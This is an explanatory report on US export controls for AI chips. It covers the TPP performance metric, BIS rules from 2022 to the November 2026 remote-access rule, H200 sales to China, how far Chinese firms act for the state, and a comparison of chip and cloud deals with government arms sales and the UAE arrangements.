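# How AI computing power spreads abroad through private firms, and what export controls miss

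## AI computing power and how export controls work

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company can buy the hardware or rent compute over a network from another company, whose machines may be on a different continent. Private firms conduct most of this trade. An American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it, a server builder installs it, and the user may be in a fourth country, paying by the hour. Some of these firms are owned by a state, borrow from one or are subject to its legal orders.

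Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep the strongest AI chips out of China and some other countries. These rules require a seller to get a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how go to certain places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian and dual-use goods, which make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

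### From a chip to a data centre

Most AI chips in this trade are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Californian company Nvidia designs most of those. GPUs began as hardware for drawing video games. AI developers adopted them because the core of an AI model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In each basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying two four-by-four grids takes 64 such steps. The specialised units that Nvidia introduced in 2017 did all 64 in one tick of the chip's clock.

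A single chip is of little use for a large model, so manufacturers mount several, often eight, in a server, which is a computer with its own ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Operators then connect hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster, using links fast enough for all the chips to work on a single job. The cluster sits in a data centre, a building that provides electricity, cooling, network connections and security. An H100, the Nvidia chip that most large AI developers wanted in 2023, draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them need up to seven megawatts, not counting cooling.

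A firm that wants such a cluster can buy the chips and construct a building for them. It then owns both, and the purchase leaves invoices and customs records. Because construction takes years, many firms instead place the chips they buy in another company's building and pay for floor space and power, an arrangement called colocation. An inspector at such a site would find that one company runs the building and another owns the servers.

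Customers can also rent computing power without receiving any chips. A rental provider owns or leases AI servers and sells time on them. The customer logs in, loads its own data and software, trains whatever model it likes and takes the result away, while the chips stay where they are. Lawyers call this service infrastructure as a service, and recent US rules use the phrase remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, uses that phrase for the use of chips in another company's data centre when the customer receives none of the underlying goods, software or technology. The most limited form of access is calling a finished model. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but does not control the chips or see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

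A team can train a model equally well on chips it owns or chips it rents, but US law long treated the two very differently.

### One number for a chip's power

BIS needed a single measure of how powerful a chip is, and it settled on total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × b

MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 peaks at about 494.7 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its result is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. Nvidia's later B200 peaks at about 1,125 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives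 36,000.

Anyone calculating a chip's score from a product sheet can make two mistakes. The first is to use the speeds Nvidia often quotes for data in which half the entries are zeros, which are double the dense-data speeds that BIS counts. The second is to use a lower score when a chip's score differs by bit length, because the highest one applies.

BIS has applicants calculate the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, which is the H100's value. The same allowance would cover fewer than 750 B200s.

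| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | below |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | below |
| B200 | 36,000 | above |
| B300 | 56,000 | above |

The H20 and B300 values follow from ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. The H100 and H200 share a row because they calculate at the same speed. The H200 has more and faster memory, which matters a lot for running large models, but TPP does not take memory into account.

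### What the controls attach to

Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a national of a third country. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

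Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders 100 servers from the United States, each with eight B200s, for a combined 28.8 million TPP. The delivery is an export. If the company sends half the servers on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if it sells the rest to another firm in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer. American rules continue to apply each time the servers are resold.

Whether any of those steps needs a licence depends partly on the item and its destination. BIS gives controlled goods a classification number. The important ones here are 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them, so a chip is still controlled when it is inside a server. BIS also sorts countries into groups, and the strictest for this purpose is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according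 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, while most of the rules list Macau separately beside D:5.

Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who receives the goods. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Separate controls apply to military users and to any company whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. End-use controls apply to exports for particular purposes, such as weapons development or a supercomputer in China, even when neither the goods nor the buyer would otherwise be restricted.

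BIS can approve exports that require a licence, and its review policy often matters more than the requirement itself. It may review applications under a presumption of approval, under a presumption of denial, or case by case. Much of the policy change since 2022 has been to the review policy, while the licence requirement stayed the same.

### Goods from outside the United States

Many of Nvidia's chips could reach a customer in Asia without entering the United States, because TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Two rules still bring foreign-made goods under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is covered if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for goods going to a few embargoed countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts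 can need a US licence if the factory that made it relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

The second doctrine reaches further. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List and applied the direct product rule to them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any foundry making chips for these companies therefore needed a BIS licence before delivering them. BIS widened the doctrine again in December 2024. This leverage depends on foreign factories needing American tools, so it weakens as they learn to work without them.

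### Why the older controls fit states best

The controls in force before November 2026 work well for one kind of buyer, such as a defence ministry ordering a supercomputer. The ministry belongs to a country that BIS can put on a list, and its purpose is military. The machine is physically shipped across a border, and the ministry itself uses it after it arrives. Country groups, military end-user rules and the Entity List would each catch the purchase.

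A private corporate group has no reason to keep all its operations in one country. Its parent may be in Hangzhou, its purchasing arm in Singapore, its servers in Malaysia and its paying users almost anywhere. An official who knows where the chips were shipped still doesn't know much about who is using them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, justified restricting private firms inside China by citing the Chinese government's military modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces. If civilian and military users cannot be told apart, controlling exports to the whole country is blunt but coherent. This reasoning becomes weaker when the Chinese firm operates in another country.

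Export controls have for some time applied to companies as well as states. The Entity List includes many companies, and the ultimate-parent test, in force for advanced chips since November 2023, covers firms based on their corporate ownership, wherever they are located. That test was the most important repair to the older system, but it still depended on a delivery. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. If the Singapore company described earlier keeps its servers and rents them to a firm in Beijing, there is no export, no reexport and arguably no in-country transfer.

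Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this to Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in nearby countries. Some of the imports may also have fed diversion, the movement of controlled goods to users or places that the rules do not allow. Import totals alone do not distinguish diverted chips from those rented out.

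BIS has since changed course, with a remote access rule in force from 19 November 2026. It also argues that its 2023 wording, which covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, applied to some rentals from the start. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the agency's example of a Chinese firm that takes more than half of a data centre's compute. Companies that read the wording more narrowly now face legal risk over past deals.

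### From October 2022 to January 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 created the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications and an end-use control on supercomputers in China. A chip needed a licence for China if it both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, near copies of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100.

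BIS closed that gap with a second rule, released in October 2023 and effective from 17 November. The rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. The top category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they are dense enough. A lower category starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density. Nvidia's next model for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370.

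The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to country groups that include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and added the ultimate-parent test (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023). These groups did not include Singapore or Malaysia. Applications for D:5 countries, Macau and firms with a parent there faced a presumption of denial, and most others a presumption of approval. BIS disagreed with a commenter who said that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, but it did simplify the rule.

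In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close US partners would have had almost unrestricted access, embargoed countries would have stayed shut out, and the rest would have faced quantity limits. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for trusted status and build widely, provided they kept no more than 25 per cent of their AI compute outside the partner countries and less than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models for the first time.

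It was the first US chip rule to regulate each multinational firm as a whole, and it limited how much compute each company could put in each place. Chip and AI executives opposed it, and European Union officials feared that it would restrict access to needed chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later.

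Policy towards China itself then loosened. The Trump administration had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but later allowed them again. It went further in December, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the US government's share of the sales at 25 per cent.

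BIS wrote the change into its rules on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, applications to export from the United States to users in China or Macau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half the total processing power of that product that US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, normally by sampling. The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks on its own customers to keep military users and parties on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

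The easier treatment applies only to chips going to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips going to a Chinese company's site in a third country. So under the January rule, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur.

The importance of this opening is disputed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it cut the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best that Nvidia could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, measured in TPP. They find the H200 only marginally stronger than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese design. But they put Huawei's production at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, so China would gain mainly from the number of chips it could buy. They also doubt that controls of this kind hold for long, citing Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery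 from rivals during the industrial revolution. That precedent may not apply well to chips, because a chip design ages in two or three years and even a delay too short to matter for a loom can be useful.

### The H200 sales since January 2026

In practice, selling H200 chips to private Chinese companies required approval from both the US and Chinese governments. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a congressional hearing that, as far as he knew, the department had approved no sales. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the firms pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain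 minimal* that more buyers had licences but almost no chips had been delivered. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted one at a time. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each firm's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that she gave no reason. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is temporary or permanent.

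About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which relies on Reuters. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales or the count is too high. If the chips are in Hong Kong, US export law already treats them as having arrived in China, and the permission they lack is Beijing's.

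## Deciding how far a private firm acts for a state

When both Washington and Beijing must approve a purchase, as with the H200 chips, an official reviewing it has to work out whether the buyer is acting for commercial reasons or for a government. Large Chinese technology firms are usually acting partly for each.

A state-backed private firm is a company run for profit that also has state ownership, state finance, state direction or legal duties to a state. Every company in China fits this definition because it has legal duties to the Chinese state, so the label "state-backed" adds almost no information there. It is more useful to record which of the four links a company has and what each gives the government power over. For example, a government can have a say in which videos a company streams but not in which servers it rents. The same checks work outside China, for instance on Gulf technology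 firms owned by government investment funds.

### Ownership

When a government holds most of a firm's shares, company registers and stock exchange filings are usually enough to decide how far the firm acts for the state, since a majority owner can appoint and dismiss the management. This is harder to judge when the government has only a very small holding with special rights, known as golden shares or, among Chinese officials, special management shares.

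In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask media companies for a stake of at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content (The Irish Times, 2023). These "golden shares" were meant to let media companies grow with private and foreign money without the government losing its influence over them, according to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate-ownership data. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* reports that in 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all online news providers to adopt the system.

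A company register will show the government's 1 per cent stake, and often the name of the new director, but not the contract. The Irish Times found it unclear what rights the government would gain in many of these deals. The publicly known rights mostly concern content, and a right to review videos is weak evidence of a right to approve server leases. A firm with no government shareholder may still have state finance, instructions or legal duties, none of which the ultimate-parent test in US chip rules covers.

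### Finance

State finance includes subsidies, equity from government funds, and loans from policy banks, which are state lenders that exist to support government objectives. Prospectuses and the notes to a company's accounts disclose some of it. But the Chinese government also controls the country's largest commercial banks, and most big Chinese companies borrow from them, so a loan from one of these banks is weak evidence by itself that a firm acts for the state. An interest rate well below the market's, or a condition about what the borrower must build or buy, would be much stronger evidence, but lenders rarely publish either.

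State money sometimes goes to a firm's customers instead of the firm. The China Development Bank, a policy bank, has financed foreign telephone operators that were buying Huawei equipment, and these loans appear in the operators' accounts, not Huawei's. So it helps to find out who lends to the buyer.

Chinese technology firms also make loans and investments. Alibaba lent money to a company connected with Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia, and Tencent has invested in the chip designer Enflame. Beijing wants companies like Enflame to grow, but that does not make Tencent's investment government money.

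### Direction

Governments direct companies through industrial plans, procurement rules, permits and private instructions. A published plan is easy to find but shows only what the government wants, so a specific instruction is better evidence of how far a firm acts for the state. In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to submit their plans for buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip, and told some companies that it intended to authorise the purchases. That account comes from *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

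Following government instructions does not make a company an arm of its government. Nvidia has to follow American licence terms and share its Chinese H200 revenue with the US government. It has also told cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. Few people would call Nvidia state-backed on that evidence. Stronger evidence would be a company doing something expensive because officials wanted it, with no commercial reason or legal obligation to do it.

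### Legal duty

The Chinese legal duty that Western governments cite most often is in the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (June 2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Intelligence bodies may also require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary support", according to Du and Yu (2020) in *China Laws Portal*. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, interprets this as an affirmative duty to give Chinese intelligence agencies access or to collaborate with them.

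The law is so broad that it is a poor way to tell companies apart. An early analysis in Lawfare pointed out that the law's duties may sometimes apply to foreign companies operating in China. The American counterintelligence centre says the law may also force Chinese employees of US companies to help. Going by the text alone, the Shanghai office of an American manufacturer could have much the same duty as Alibaba.

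The law's text also does not show how often it is used. Because people who cooperate must keep quiet, a lack of known cases proves little. Chinese secrecy law now also covers "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) considers the boundaries even less clear as a result. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, concludes that the 2017 law largely codified existing practice, so companies probably received such requests before it passed.

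Article 7 covers intelligence work, and its wording does not make clear whether an army laboratory could rely on it to get time on a company's servers. The location of a server matters less than one might expect, because a server in Malaysia is outside Chinese jurisdiction but the engineer who has its password may be in Beijing.

### China Telecom, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance

China Telecom is openly state-owned, but it is hard to say who uses the chips on its network. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, which US rules bar from sale to China, through monitoring tools that operators had left open to the internet. Liu, in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, connected them to China Telecom, though Lava did not name the carrier. Lava also warned, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on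 China IPs* (2026), that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is somewhere else, and that the finding did not establish any violation. In addition, an internet address often identifies the company that sold the connection, and the server may belong to one of its customers.

Huawei has no listed shares and describes itself as owned by its employees through a trade union body. Chinese trade unions belong to an official federation under Communist Party leadership, so this description is weak evidence either way. The strongest evidence concerns whether the state directs the company. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese AI chips, and Huawei makes the most powerful ones. This makes state control hard to measure in Huawei's case, because the company would sell as many chips to Chinese buyers as it could make whether it was following orders or seeking only profit.

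Alibaba's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and its shares trade in Hong Kong and New York. In a 2026 filing to the Hong Kong exchange, Alibaba explained that each share carries one vote but that the Alibaba Partnership, a group drawn mainly from its senior managers, has special rights to nominate directors. A government fund could buy many shares without gaining those rights. The known state holding is in a subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, which is connected with the Youku video service and the UCWeb browser. In January 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator took 1 per cent of the subsidiary, which appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* puts the entertainment and culture arm at about 4 per cent of Alibaba's revenue. The stake is good evidence that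 the government wanted influence over videos, but little evidence of its influence over the cloud business, where the AI chips are.

The government is more directly involved in ByteDance. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*, a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main domestic subsidiary, in April 2021, and Wu Shugang, a government official, joined the board. Asia Fund Managers reports that the deal gave the fund the right to nominate one of the company's three directors. The government therefore has a real say in the domestic business, though its one director cannot outvote the other two.

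For a lease abroad, it matters which ByteDance company signs, because Wu sits on the board of one Chinese subsidiary. The lenders' behavior is also evidence, since lenders who hesitate when legal risk rises are probably lending for commercial reasons. After the US changed its rules in November 2026, bankers began to reconsider a plan to finance Nvidia chips that the Singapore firm Aolani Cloud would buy to serve ByteDance, the Wall Street Journal reported in an article carried by Hindustan Times.

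### Military-civil fusion and the profit motive

Some American officials would say that these distinctions hardly matter because of China's strategy of military-civil fusion. If the army can obtain whatever its commercial suppliers have, a rule that stops sales only to the army will fail, so the controls must cover the suppliers too. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument.

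Its main evidence is the failure of an earlier export control. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the chips and passed them on, and the university kept using the banned Xeons to build some of the world's leading supercomputers.

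This case is strong evidence that if almost anyone in a country may buy a chip, the army can buy it too under another name. That would be true even if Alibaba and Tencent cared only about their shareholders. The case supports the slightly broader argument less well, because the middlemen were shell companies, and no established technology firm handed its own equipment to the army. It leaves open what a particular Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia would do.

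In 2021, Congress ordered the Pentagon to publish a list of companies that the department considers linked to the Chinese military, known as the 1260H list. The Pentagon added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, when the list reached 188 entities, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* notes that the list now includes well-known companies that the state does not own and that few people associate with defence.

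The Pentagon's list records a government's conclusions, and the public cannot see all the evidence behind them. In February 2026 the Pentagon had posted a version that included Alibaba and Baidu and withdrawn it minutes later without explanation (Fortune, 2026), so diplomacy may have affected the timing. Alibaba denies any military ties and describes its products as tools for retail, logistics and enterprise technology. It sued in June, and on 26 October a judge granted a preliminary injunction, but only on a side issue about its lobbyists. Alibaba stayed on the list while the main case continued (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

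Alibaba's defence is a version of the usual reply to the fusion argument, which is that these firms mostly follow profit. The reply is persuasive about why they buy chips, since a company with hundreds of millions of users has plenty of non-military uses for computing power. But it does not answer the fusion argument, because companies that follow profit also sell to armies, which pay well. A compliance officer can believe that Alibaba bought a cluster for commercial reasons and still think a military customer might one day rent part of it.

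### Nvidia chips and Beijing's wishes

The two views predict different behaviour when the government wants a firm to buy one product but another would be more profitable. This has happened with AI chips since 2025. Beijing wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips to help the domestic industry grow, but the firms preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with familiar software.

The Chinese government could enforce its preference for domestic chips where it controlled the money or the border. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). When Washington decided to allow H200 exports, Chinese authorities asked the big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reported. The companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but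 in early January 2026 Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter the country.

Later that month Beijing approved the purchase of a combined total of more than 400,000 H200 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but the conditions were so restrictive that the firms were not placing orders. Officials also discussed making buyers take domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba Get Beijing Nod to Buy Nvidia's H200 Chips*. In May the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed Beijing for the lack of any shipments, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

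By July the Chinese government had eased its restrictions slightly, letting firms apply for chips if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) reports that the two firms received 10,000 each in August. James puts their American allowances at up to 100,000 each, so each firm had imported about a tenth of its limit.

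The same companies kept using Nvidia hardware outside mainland China. The Wall Street Journal found that China's top AI labs still relied on it to build their flagship models, especially for the intensive early stage of training, and that many used it through data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware, and ByteDance and Alibaba have pursued similar leases.

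Calling this defiance, and concluding that the state's hold on these firms is weak, seems to misread Beijing's position, or at least to oversimplify it.

 

Beijing required most licensed H200s to stay outside the mainland, which amounted to telling firms to use Nvidia chips abroad. Chinese officials also had ways to stop the leases. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, regulators blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers.

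Beijing had a good reason for restraint, since a strict rule in favour of domestic chips would have held back China's own AI labs. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at no more than 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July easing as a temporary way to relieve a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

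The firms most likely chose their hardware for commercial reasons, within limits that the government set and could tighten. Beijing seems able to block purchases, especially at the border and in projects it pays for, but there is much less evidence that officials choose what each company buys. Evidence from chip purchases is limited, though, because they are routine, expensive and fairly easy to observe, whereas a request under the National Intelligence Law would be secret. A company that usually gets the hardware it prefers might still comply with such a request at once.

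The American remote access rule of November 2026 led Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to start moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers within two weeks. This account comes from *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne that relies on four unnamed people. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia purchases and rentals. Alibaba intends to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance on chips of its own design.

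All three firms already used some Chinese chips, but they had kept large Nvidia budgets while Chinese officials spent a year encouraging them to buy domestic chips. They have not decided how much of that spending to shift, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. An analyst who saw only their 2027 purchases of Chinese chips could easily conclude that they were obeying Beijing rather than responding to the American rule.

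## Comparing a firm's sale with a transfer between states

Comparing a chip deal with an arms sale is useful because governments have spent decades working out how to keep track of weapons after selling them. The comparison covers who signs the contract, who licenses it, what the buyer promises, who can see how the buyer uses the goods, and whether the supplier can withdraw them.

### How a government sells weapons

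The US government sells weapons to other governments through a programme called Foreign Military Sales. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes the process. The foreign government sends a letter of request, often after discussing its needs and eligibility with American officials. The State Department decides whether to approve the sale, and a Pentagon agency works out the price, schedule and terms. If the sale is large enough, the State Department must notify Congress 15 to 30 days beforehand. Congress can then block it by joint resolution, according to a longer report also titled *Transfer of Defense Articles* (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023).

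The contract is a letter of offer and acceptance between the two governments. Once the buyer signs it and pays a deposit, the Pentagon orders the weapons from a manufacturer or takes them from its own stock.

Many arms-exporting countries also ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and promises not to pass them on without permission. In Foreign Military Sales, the letter of offer contains these promises. American officials run a monitoring programme called Golden Sentry to check whether the buyer keeps them. Embassy staff visit sites, go through inventories and report losses or unauthorised use. The checks are stricter for some items, such as certain missiles.

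Taking weapons back is much harder. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and was still flying some of them decades after Washington cut off spare parts.

Private companies commonly sell weapons abroad too. In a direct commercial sale the US government is not a party to the contract, but the company needs a State Department licence, and the department runs its own monitoring programme, Blue Lantern. In the 2022 fiscal year the State Department licensed $153.7 billion of these sales, while foreign buyers spent $43 billion of their own money through the government programme. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a licence does not always lead to a delivery. A chip sale differs mainly because the buyer is usually a company as well, so often no government on the buyer's side has promised anything.

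### A chip sale and a cloud contract

In an ordinary chip sale, two companies sign a purchase contract. If the sale needs no licence, the chips can leave the country without any official reviewing the deal. If it needs one, BIS can attach conditions to the licence, which the exporter has to meet and often passes on to the buyer.

Once the chips have arrived, neither the seller nor an official can easily tell whose work is running on them.

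Since 19 November 2026, the law has required exporters to do some of what an end-user certificate does. An exporter shipping covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient that it will need BIS authorisation if it later uses them to provide restricted access to Chinese and certain other companies. The exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre does not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. These are still promises between companies, and a seller that wants the order has some reason not to check the buyer too closely.

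A cloud customer only has to accept the provider's terms of service. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it does not normally inspect the customer's data or models. It can close the account within minutes, but this only stops further use of the chips. The customer keeps any trained model it has already downloaded.

| | Government arms sale | Chip sale | Cloud contract |
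|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Two governments | Usually two companies | Usually two companies |
| Who licenses (December 2026) | State Department approves; Congress can block | BIS, if the chip, destination, user or use requires it | No licence for the rental itself; BIS may require one for the chips behind it |
| What the buyer promises | Limits on use and retransfer | Terms of the sale and any licence | Provider's terms of service |
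| Who can see the use | US officials, through inspections | Mainly the buyer | Provider sees the account and the amount of use, rarely the content |
| What the supplier can withdraw | Parts, support and later deliveries | Support and later deliveries | Access, at once |

A cloud contract gives the supplier the most power to cut off a customer, but governments have the least say in it. Officials should therefore examine the cloud provider at least as closely as the customer's signed commitments.

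### The United Arab Emirates

In the Gulf, governments negotiate the terms and companies buy and run the equipment. The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes an agreement between the two governments under which G42, an Emirati AI company, leads a consortium with American partners. The planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 has Emirati state backing, and its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

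The agreement did not remove the need for export licences. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on security and reporting conditions that the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not specify. If each GB300 counts as a single B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, each company's allowance was nearly 2 billion TPP. That is more than 70 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country receive in a year without a licence.

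Still, 35,000 chips would use only a small share of the campus's power. Humain's first order of B300s was about 6,000 chips for 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts, or 8 per cent of the campus's first gigawatt.

BIS went much further on 10 July 2026, when its Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. Most Emirati buyers still need a licence for advanced chips. But the rule exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule doesn't limit how many chips these exempt buyers can purchase.

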